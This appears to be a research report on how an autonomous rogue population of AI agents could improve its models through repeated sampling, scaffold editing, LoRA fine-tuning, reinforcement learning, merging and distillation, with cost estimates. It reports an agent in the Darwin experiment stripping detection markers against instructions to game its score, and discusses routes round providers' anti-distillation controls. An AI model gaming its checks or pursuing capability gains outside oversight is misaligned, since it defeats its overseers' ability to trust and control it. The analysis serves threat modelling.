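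Repeated attempts can lift a weak model above a stronger one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open-weight DeepSeek model up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite. The share of problems it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. Using a weaker model repeatedly could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

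But repetition achieves little when p is close to zero. If p is one in 100,000, 10,000 attempts give only a 9.5% chance of at least one success. Brown and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of older models, on a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none of them in 10,000 attempts at each.

A decent average can hide many such tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a small Llama model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. They actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped less than one might hope, because it tended to fail on the same problems.

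### Tasks without a reliable checker

Repeated attempts help little if the agent can't tell which one worked. In Brown and colleagues' mathematics test, 10,000 attempts produced at least one correct answer for 98% of problems. When the team picked one answer per problem by majority vote or with a scoring model, the best method was right on about 41% of problems, barely more than with 100 attempts.

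A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits an agent's success rate, however many attempts the agent makes. Suppose a fraction p of the agent's answers are correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then p ÷ (p + f(1 − p)). With p = 5% and f = 10%, that is 0.05 ÷ 0.145, or 34%. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but about two-thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong. With the same checker and a stronger model with p = 50%, 91% of accepted answers would be correct.

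Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that weaker models more often wrote code that passed basic tests but failed more thorough ones. As a result, some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however much computation they used. When a wrong answer was penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

A rogue population can easily check some of its work. For example, after setting up a copy, an agent can send it a request and see whether it answers. The population has no good way to check its choice of long-term strategy or its judgment of whether a stranger is trustworthy. Other tasks don't allow 50 attempts, because the agents may lose an account or alert a defender if they fail.

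### Gaming the score

Scaffold editing depends on checkers even more than repeated attempts do, because an error in the score affects every later generation. In one experiment with the Darwin system, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never used. The scoring program detected this by looking for markers that the scaffold added to its records of real tool use. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent by removing the markers, against instructions, so that the program could no longer detect invented results. The team had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the code.

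The researchers caught the trick by reading the changes. A rogue population would have no human reviewers, and its agents would have to write their own tests, which a later generation might learn to pass without improving. Staying in operation is harder to fake, since agents with a broken scaffold would eventually run out of money or machines. But that test is slow and partly depends on luck, so it would work poorly for comparing hundreds of small edits.

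### Laboratories can use the same methods

Frontier developers can apply all these methods to stronger models, with more computing power and with people to check the results. A better scaffold may also help a stronger model more. The scaffold that the Darwin system evolved on SWE-bench added 10 points to o3-mini's score and 40.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. New models can also make old scaffold work unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues note that recent models need simpler scaffolds on current coding tests, but the researchers expect memory, advanced tools and outside checks to remain useful for harder work.

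The agents' best chance of gaining on the laboratories this way is in narrow tasks that the laboratories have little reason to practise, such as getting a model to run on unfamiliar household hardware. The agents would face this task constantly, could learn from notes on earlier attempts, and could easily tell whether a copy worked.

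## What do fine-tuning and merging achieve outside large laboratories?

Rewriting a scaffold or sampling more answers leaves a model's capability ceiling unchanged. Agents that hold the model's weights can also alter them, by fine-tuning the model or merging it with others, which costs far less than pretraining a new one. Academics, start-ups and hobbyists regularly do this with open-weight models, so their results are a fair guide to what a rogue population with modest means could do. Agents that use a closed model can alter it only if the provider sells a fine-tuning service, and only within that service's limits.

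### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. The computation is the same as in pretraining, but there is much less of it. For a model of 70 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of examples:

- computation: 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP
- time on H100s at 40% of peak speed: about 29 chip-hours
- cost at $2 per chip-hour: about $58

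Good examples for fine-tuning are harder to get than computing power. The agents could write their own and keep those that pass a check, or copy a stronger model's answers.

Memory is the main hardware obstacle, because training software keeps several numbers for each weight. Commonly, it uses 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient (which shows how to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 GB, the combined memory of 14 chips with 80 GB each.

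*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids most of this cost. A model's weights are arranged in tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and learns a small change, BA, to add to it. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA is the same size as W, but training sets only r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. With 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, the example in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), training sets 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

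Frozen weights need no gradients or running averages, so at 16 bits they take only 2 bytes each, or 140 GB for 70 billion parameters. The learned part, called an adapter, might have 200 million parameters and need about 3 GB at 16 bytes each. Users can compress the frozen weights further, to 4 bits each, or 35 GB in total. The table gives the minimum number of 80 GB chips for each method. The real number is somewhat higher because the adapter and the training text also take memory.

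| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit weights | LoRA, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion parameters) | 560 | 70 | 18 |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion) | 151 | 19 | 5 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that can run a model at 4 bits therefore already have most of the hardware they need to fine-tune it with LoRA, though some quality may be lost. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning, but they tested it on tasks such as classifying sentences, summarising conversations and writing database queries. They acknowledge that harder tasks need more trainable parameters.

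Adapters are also easy to share. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB. An adapter of 200 million parameters takes up 400 MB, which an agent could download in a few seconds over a fast connection. The agent could then add BA to W permanently, so the altered model would run as fast as the original. If one group of agents paid to train an adapter, every copy with the same base weights could use it. But an adapter fits only the weights it was trained on, so the population would have to train its adapters again when it moved to a new open-weight release, though it could reuse the training examples.

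### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers to imitate if a program can check the results, as with a mathematics problem whose answer is known or code that has to pass tests. In a popular version, the model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm subtracts the average score for that problem from the score of each attempt. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The algorithm then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

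Fine-tuning on small budgets has produced large gains on mathematics tests. In February 2025, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, released DeepScaleR, which it had trained from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for about $4,500. For ProRL, Nvidia researchers (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same DeepSeek model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 problems. The most ambitious of these projects is INTELLECT-3, which the start-up Prime Intellect built (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025).

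| Project | Starting model | Computing | Rough cost | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | up to 300 H100-hours (estimate) | $600 | OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 39.6% |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 | AIME 2024 | 28.8% | 43.1% |
| ProRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16,000 H100-hours | $32,000 | AIME 2024 | 28.5% | 48.1% |
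| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | up to 740,000 H200-hours | $1.5 million | AIME 2025 | 82.0% | 88.0% |

The costs are estimates at $2 per chip-hour, except for DeepScaleR's, which is the team's own figure. The 300-hour estimate assumes that every attempt ran to its maximum length and that the chips ran at a fifth of their peak speed. Returns diminish quickly. ProRL cost about seven times as much as DeepScaleR and gained about five more points on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

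INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Senghaas and colleagues had 512 H200 chips for two months to train it, including trial runs. They first fine-tuned the base model on a collection of about 217 billion tokens, much of it reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 model, so part of the result comes from distillation. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. A step took about 25 minutes on 480 chips, and nearly three-quarters of those chips only generated attempts. At $2 per chip-hour, a step costs $400, or about 10 cents an attempt.

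The "before" score for INTELLECT-3 is that of GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai had already post-trained from the same base model. This is the right comparison for a rogue population, which could have downloaded that model for free. INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air by 7.8 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench and 8 on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but by only 1.1 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Z.ai's newer GLM-4.6, which has more than three times as many parameters as INTELLECT-3, did better than it on five of the six tests. Agents with enough chips to run the larger model would have gained more by downloading it than by spending $1.5 million on training.

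The next such project should take less effort, though perhaps not less computing, because Prime Intellect published its training software, tasks and full recipe along with the weights. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when training stopped, so they don't show the limit of what the method can achieve with this base model.

### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only helps it use those it acquired in pretraining. If it only helps the model use existing abilities, a population that trained its model this way would soon get no further gains.

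Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

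Fine-tuning can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training reinforces successful attempts, so the success rate on A rises to 90%, but attempts at B succeed too rarely to be rewarded, and its rate falls to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

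Models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which could inflate the base models' scores. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand on the hardest problems in one set. The base model had answered 25 of them correctly, and for 24 of those it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They also found that the base model was usually already likely to write the solutions that the trained model produced.

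Chen and colleagues think this evidence proves less than it seems to. They followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. Some of the apparent gains may be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found a similar balance. After standard training, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4%.

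Chen and colleagues blame the losses on training too long on problems the model can already solve. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, single-attempt accuracy on two hard test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They instead train almost entirely on problems the model has just failed in all eight attempts, making those failed answers less likely. This prevented the losses, but on three of four tests it raised pass@256 by less than half a point over the base model. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30.

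ProRL is better evidence that training can add new abilities. Liu and colleagues trained a model for more than 2,000 steps and reported that it learned to solve some logic puzzles that the original model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model had been weakest.

Experiments on models trained from scratch help explain why the results differ. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes models of 100 million parameters pretrained on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems within this range did not raise pass@128 on them. Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised it by up to 42% on harder problems.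 The models also needed some earlier exposure to the setting in which the arithmetic appeared. Reinforcement learning helped if that setting had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it had made up 0.1% or less.

*Select and Improve* (2026) supports the point about exposure. In its experiments, the model already had each skill separately, but reinforcement learning taught it to chain them together only if the earlier fine-tuning data had contained some chains.

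Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that a short run of reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly strengthened internal features tied to formatting, such as starting a new step or marking the final answer. Strengthening the same features by hand, without training, reproduced around 80% of the gain. Much of the early improvement therefore came from presenting answers in a form the grading program could read. In a related model, they found 29 problems that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong on its first try, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

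Longer training had a larger effect, raising the share of answers that were correct regardless of format from 30% to 40.8% after a further 2,000 steps. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also reports 13 internal features that were absent early in training and appeared later, and interprets them as newly built reasoning behaviour. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no such change in how a 1-billion-parameter model represents arithmetic errors. The model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems out of 128.

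The evidence suggests that short training on familiar subjects mostly makes a model more reliable, while long training on tasks slightly too hard for it can add some ability. Most of these experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so they are weak evidence of what frontier laboratories gain from much larger runs on long practical tasks.

Reliability alone would help a rogue population a lot, especially on tasks that allow only one attempt. But this gain would not simply add to the gain from repeated sampling, because both rely on correct answers that the model could already produce, and training can remove some of the rarer ones.

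### Merging models

Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one without further training. In the simplest version, each weight of the new model is the average of the corresponding weights in the old ones. This needs storage and a little ordinary computing, but no training chips.

Averaging models works badly when fine-tuning has changed the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose three models descend from one ancestor, and fine-tuning changed one weight by +0.08 in the first, +0.06 in the second and −0.04 in the third. The average change is about +0.03, which weakens what the first two models learned. TIES-Merging, a method from 2023, discards the smallest changes in each model, picks the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. Here it would give +0.07. Another method, DARE, drops a random share of each model's changes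 and scales up the rest, so that fewer of them conflict.

Each method has settings to choose, such as how much of each model to use in each layer. Akiba and colleagues (2024), at the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, chose them with an evolutionary search, which tested models merged with many different settings and derived new settings from the best. They merged a Japanese-language model with two mathematics models. The merged model solved about 52% of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, compared with 30% for the best of the three original models.

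In *LaMDAgent*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2025) widened the search to whole sequences of fine-tuning and merging steps, chosen by an AI agent. Accuracy at using tools rose by 9 points, and the model followed instructions as well as before. Using less data reduced the computation needed for the search, but searching on smaller models caused new problems. A recipe that works on a small model may therefore not work on a large one.

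Simple merging requires models with a common ancestor. The units inside a neural network have no natural order, so two models trained from different random starting points may both learn to recognise dates but use different units to do it. Averaging their weights position by position therefore mixes unrelated numbers and usually ruins both. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so models fine-tuned from the same ancestor keep its arrangement of units. Models from different developers usually also differ in their number of layers and their vocabulary, so many weights have no counterpart. Agents could not average Kimi with GLM, but they could send each task to whichever model did it better.

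Merging would suit a scattered population, because agents on separate machines could each fine-tune the same open model for a different job and exchange only the finished adapters. They would still need a reliable test for telling good merges from bad ones. A merged model may combine skills in ways that none of its parents could, as the Japanese mathematics model did, but it has no source of knowledge beyond them.

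### Specialist skill, general capability and forgetting

The same weights serve every task, so training that improves one skill can damage another, which researchers call forgetting. It can occur even within the subject being trained, as with the 6.3% of problems lost in *Flat-RLVR*. Developers limit forgetting by mixing in examples of other tasks and stopping training early. Chen and colleagues compared 5 passes through the data with 20, using a variant of reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers more than it rewards right ones. On Minerva, the shorter training kept pass@256 within 1.5 points of the base model but gave up about three points of single-attempt accuracy.

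LoRA would give a rogue population a further safeguard because it leaves the original weights intact. An agent could load one adapter to repair software and another to answer customers, and remove both to restore the original model. This works well for separate jobs, but a long task that needs several skills at once would require a merged adapter or a single broader one, and forgetting would again be a risk.

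The agents' potential gains depend on how much training the developer had already done. Z.ai had post-trained GLM-4.5-Air thoroughly for mathematics, code and science, and Prime Intellect needed a large cluster to improve on it by a few points. A small budget might achieve much more on tasks that developers neglect, such as setting up copies on unfamiliar hardware.

The laboratories would stay ahead in general capability because they have stronger models and larger clusters. The agents would also have to decide whether a specialist model was worth training, since the next open-weight release might do the job better without any extra work.

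## Could it learn from frontier models by distillation?

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) is fine-tuned on examples from a stronger one (the teacher). A rogue population could therefore benefit from a frontier laboratory's training without having the laboratory's weights. It would need only the teacher's answers and a student whose weights it could alter. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions.

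### How a student learns from a teacher

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Collect questions or tasks in the subject the student should learn.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, including its reasoning if that is visible.
3. Filter out answers that are badly formatted, repetitive, too easy or wrong.
4. Fine-tune the student to reproduce the remaining answers, token by token.

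The student learns more from each example if it can also see the teacher's probabilities. At every position, the teacher computes a probability for each possible next token, then picks one. Suppose it gives "so" 60%, "but" 30% and "wait" 10%. A student learning from text alone sees only the token the teacher picked, and training minimises −log q(picked token), where q is the student's probability. With access to the teacher's probabilities p, training minimises −Σ p(w) log q(w), summed over all tokens w, so a single example shows the student the whole 60/30/10 split. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that people imitating a closed model usually can't get these probabilities. Agents using an open-weight teacher could read them directly.

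The teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes, so a student trained on the teacher's fixed answers may never see an example of how to recover from an error partway through a long task. The student can instead attempt the task itself and learn by reinforcement learning, with the teacher's grade as the score. The teacher could also grade work that no program can check, such as a plan or a written report.

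Anthropic believes that DeepSeek used its Claude models this way, asking them to grade answers against lists of criteria, but it doesn't report how much DeepSeek's models gained. The student may also learn to get high grades without doing the task well. DeepSeek used grades for general helpfulness in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training its R1 model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that more steps with these grades may cause this problem.

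### From copying style to copying reasoning

Early results were discouraging. Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the imitation models did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. For example, when ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model also did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training.

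Imitation worked better when it targeted a narrow task. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training the base model on the broad collection of conversations lowered its score to 15, while training it on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions raised its score to 27. A larger base model helped more than additional imitation data.

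Two projects from January 2025 got much better results with teachers that wrote out long reasoning before answering. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected reasoning from a Google Gemini model on 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 of them. It removed questions that either of two smaller models could solve, then sampled across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took seven H100-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour.

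The student's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50%. It reached 56.7% when the team made the student reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The teacher scored 60%, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test. The choice of examples seemed to matter, since training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 took 394 H100-hours and brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000.

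DeepSeek worked on a much larger scale, training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples it prepared with R1. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares some of these models with Qwen models trained on the 1,000 s1 examples. MATH consists of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond of difficult science questions.

| Student's size | MATH, 1,000 examples | MATH, 800,000 examples | GPQA, 1,000 examples | GPQA, 800,000 examples |
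|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.6% | 81.8% | 17.7% | 40.4% |
| 7 billion | 74.0% | 88.2% | 16.7% | 51.5% |
| 32 billion | 87.0% | 91.4% | 60.1% | 59.6% |

The largest student did nearly as well with 1,000 examples as with 800,000, but the small ones needed far more. The comparison is imperfect because the teachers differed and DeepSeek started its two smallest students from Qwen models that already specialised in mathematics. Still, agents confined to weak hardware would probably need much more data than agents with a large student.

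Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student could already reason after pretraining and that the 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. Training worked even though their grader marked only 53.6% of the teacher's answers correct, which fits this explanation. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable, but they concluded that distillation had taught the 7-billion-parameter R1 student new ways of reasoning, because it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Both explanations may be right, since a large model has more latent ability to activate than a small one.

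For small models, distillation has also beaten reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a comparison by DeepSeek in which a distilled model averaged 71.6% across benchmarks and its counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.5%. In a similar comparison by Mistral, the difference was much smaller, 60.7% against 58.9%.

A student model seems to pick up reasoning more easily than knowledge. *DeepDistill* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that learned only from collected answers. It nearly matched R1 on AIME 2024 (79.2% versus 79.8%) but scored lower on GPQA Diamond (65.7% versus 71.5%), which also requires scientific knowledge.

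More recently, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation can give "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning. A student model can also gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities, it reports, even if the examples contain little about those subjects. If so, broad imitation now carries over to other subjects much better than it did in 2023. But Anthropic published no scores, and it has a commercial interest in persuading governments to act against competitors that copy its models.

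### What it would cost

Collecting a dataset as large as DeepSeek's from a closed frontier model would be affordable for a fairly successful criminal group or a small company. If each example has 5,000 tokens and the teacher costs $20 per million output tokens:

- tokens: 800,000 × 5,000 = 4 billion
- cost of the teacher's answers: 4,000 million-token units × $20 = $80,000

The main uncertainty is the length of the answers. R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of mathematics competitions, and at that length the bill would be about $141,000. Examples of agents working through long tasks could be even longer. At 100,000 tokens each, $80,000 would buy only 40,000 of them.

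Training the student would cost less than obtaining the answers. At the rate Muennighoff and colleagues reported for their full dataset, training a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 examples would take about 5,300 H100-hours, or $11,000. A larger student would cost more to train, though LoRA would reduce the memory needed.

A small, carefully chosen dataset is cheaper, though not by as much as its size suggests. The s1 team needed the teacher's reasoning on all 59,000 questions before it could choose the best 1,000. At the prices assumed here, that would cost $5,900, compared with $100 for the chosen examples alone. Agents could avoid this expense by using published datasets. The s1 examples are free to download, as is much of the R1 reasoning that Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3. But free datasets come from older teachers, and would add little to a current open-weight model that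 already reasons better than those teachers.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Several companies appear to have distilled American frontier models on a scale far beyond these examples. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation, and it named more companies in September. The figures below are Anthropic's minimum counts of exchanges, each a request and a reply.

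| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | named, no figure |
| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The September report also named SenseTime without giving a figure. These counts overstate the amount of training data. An agent may need many exchanges to complete one task, and Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to answer some of their own customers. Even so, the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would cost about $3 million if each contained 1,000 output tokens, at $20 per million tokens.

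The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. According to the website Lawfare, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers in June, attributing 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba's operators. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation was common across the industry.

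Others have supported the basic accusation. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. On 8 September, three US security agencies named StepFun and the first five companies in the table. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

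This evidence makes it likely that large-scale distillation took place, but it doesn't show how much the student models improved as a result. The best Chinese open models still trail the frontier by months, so distillation on this scale has not closed the gap, though it may have narrowed it.

Whenever these companies published their weights, a rogue population would benefit from their distillation without having to do any itself. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Palisade's replication test used models from the 3.5 and 3.6 series. A population running such a model would already have some of the benefit of distillation, so further distillation might add less than the older experiments suggest.

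Governments have mostly treated distillation as a dispute between countries. The US government promised in April to counter it, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Sanctions on named companies would do little to stop AI agents with no legal identity, so controls that providers apply to every customer matter more.

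### What limits the student

Providers can make their models' output less useful for training. Anthropic says Claude now summarises its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes copied transcripts less valuable. The s1 result suggests why, since that student learned mainly from the teacher's reasoning, even when the teacher's final answer was wrong. Hiding the reasoning protects less on agentic tasks, because the customer's software has to see each command to run it, and a student could still learn from those commands.

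Providers also watch for large numbers of similar requests focused on a few skills. They can block the requests, ban the accounts and share what they find with other companies. Anthropic requires some customers to verify their identity, a kind of check that the models tested in RepliBench handled badly. These controls have not stopped well-funded companies, but they would be a greater obstacle for agents with no staff or legal identity. A ban could also cut off agents that depended on the same provider for their everyday work.

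Distillers may not have access to the strongest models. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Some abilities are also hard to extract from public models. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up trying to distil cyber skills from its Fable model because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then turned to an older Claude model and another company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. One provider's safeguards therefore do little to prevent distillation if a comparable model is available elsewhere.

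It is less clear whether a student also acquires its teacher's refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that their students became less toxic and learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did, but Anthropic says that its safeguards don't carry over to distilled models. Both claims can be true, because those students were trained on conversations that included refusals, while some of Anthropic's safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and never become part of the student.

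Above all, the student normally remains weaker than its teacher. Gudibande and colleagues describe the teacher's ability as a rough upper bound, although a student could exceed it in some areas by learning from several teachers or by adding reinforcement learning. Frontier models also keep improving. If distillation closed half of an 8-point gap on the ECI, the frontier would gain another 4 points in about three months at its recent pace, so the agents would have to repeat the process with each new teacher. MiniMax seems to have worked this way. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

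Distillation could be especially useful for moving ability from a large open-weight model to a small one. Agents could rent enough chips to run the large model for a few weeks, save its answers and train a student that runs on cheap hardware. No provider could cut off the teacher's answers. At 4 bits per parameter, the 671-billion-parameter R1 needs at least five 80 GB chips, while its 32-billion-parameter student fits on a good gaming card. *DeepDistill* reports that the student scored 7 points lower than R1 on AIME 2024 and 9 points lower on both GPQA Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

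Developers already distil their large models into the small ones they publish, so the agents might gain little general ability by doing it again. As with other fine-tuning, they have more room to improve on narrow tasks that developers have neglected.

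## Can AI agents already train better models by themselves?

People planned and ran most of the training projects described so far. A rogue population has no human engineers, so its agents would have to choose a method, find or write the examples, fix the training code when it crashed, and decide whether the new model was better than the old one. In 2026 several research groups tested whether agents could do this work. Others had agents rewrite a model's weights directly, without training.

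### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model that had been pretrained but not post-trained. The agent had 10 hours and a single H100 to raise the model's score on one benchmark. It could use the internet but got no starter code, data or advice. Pairing four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven benchmarks made 28 tasks. The rules barred agents from training on the test questions, altering the test program or submitting a different model. Another AI model checked for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the original base model's score.

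In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, to write short Python functions. The untrained model failed all 20 problems in a first check. The agent searched the web for coding examples, wrote a LoRA training script and added a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. The agent then cut the set to 20,000 examples and added a missing file that the model needed to load, and the trained model scored 28.7%. A final round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's own model.

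The table shows scores averaged across the four base models. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks where official post-training raises scores only a little.

| Model tested | Overall | AIME 2025 (hard maths) | GSM8K (school maths) | GPQA (science) | HumanEval (coding) | BFCL (function calling) | Creative writing | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% | 29.2% | 87.0% | 36.2% | 71.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% | 43.3% |
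| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 5.0% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 24.7% | 75.9% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Untrained, with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 5.1% | 45.0% | 22.6% | 31.5% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| Trained by GLM-5 (open-weight) | 13.9% | 0.8% | 40.3% | 15.2% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Trained by Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 10.3% | 2.5% | 19.8% | 11.1% | 19.5% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 7.5% |
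| Untrained | 7.5% | 1.7% | 20.4% | 8.5% | 12.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 9.5% |

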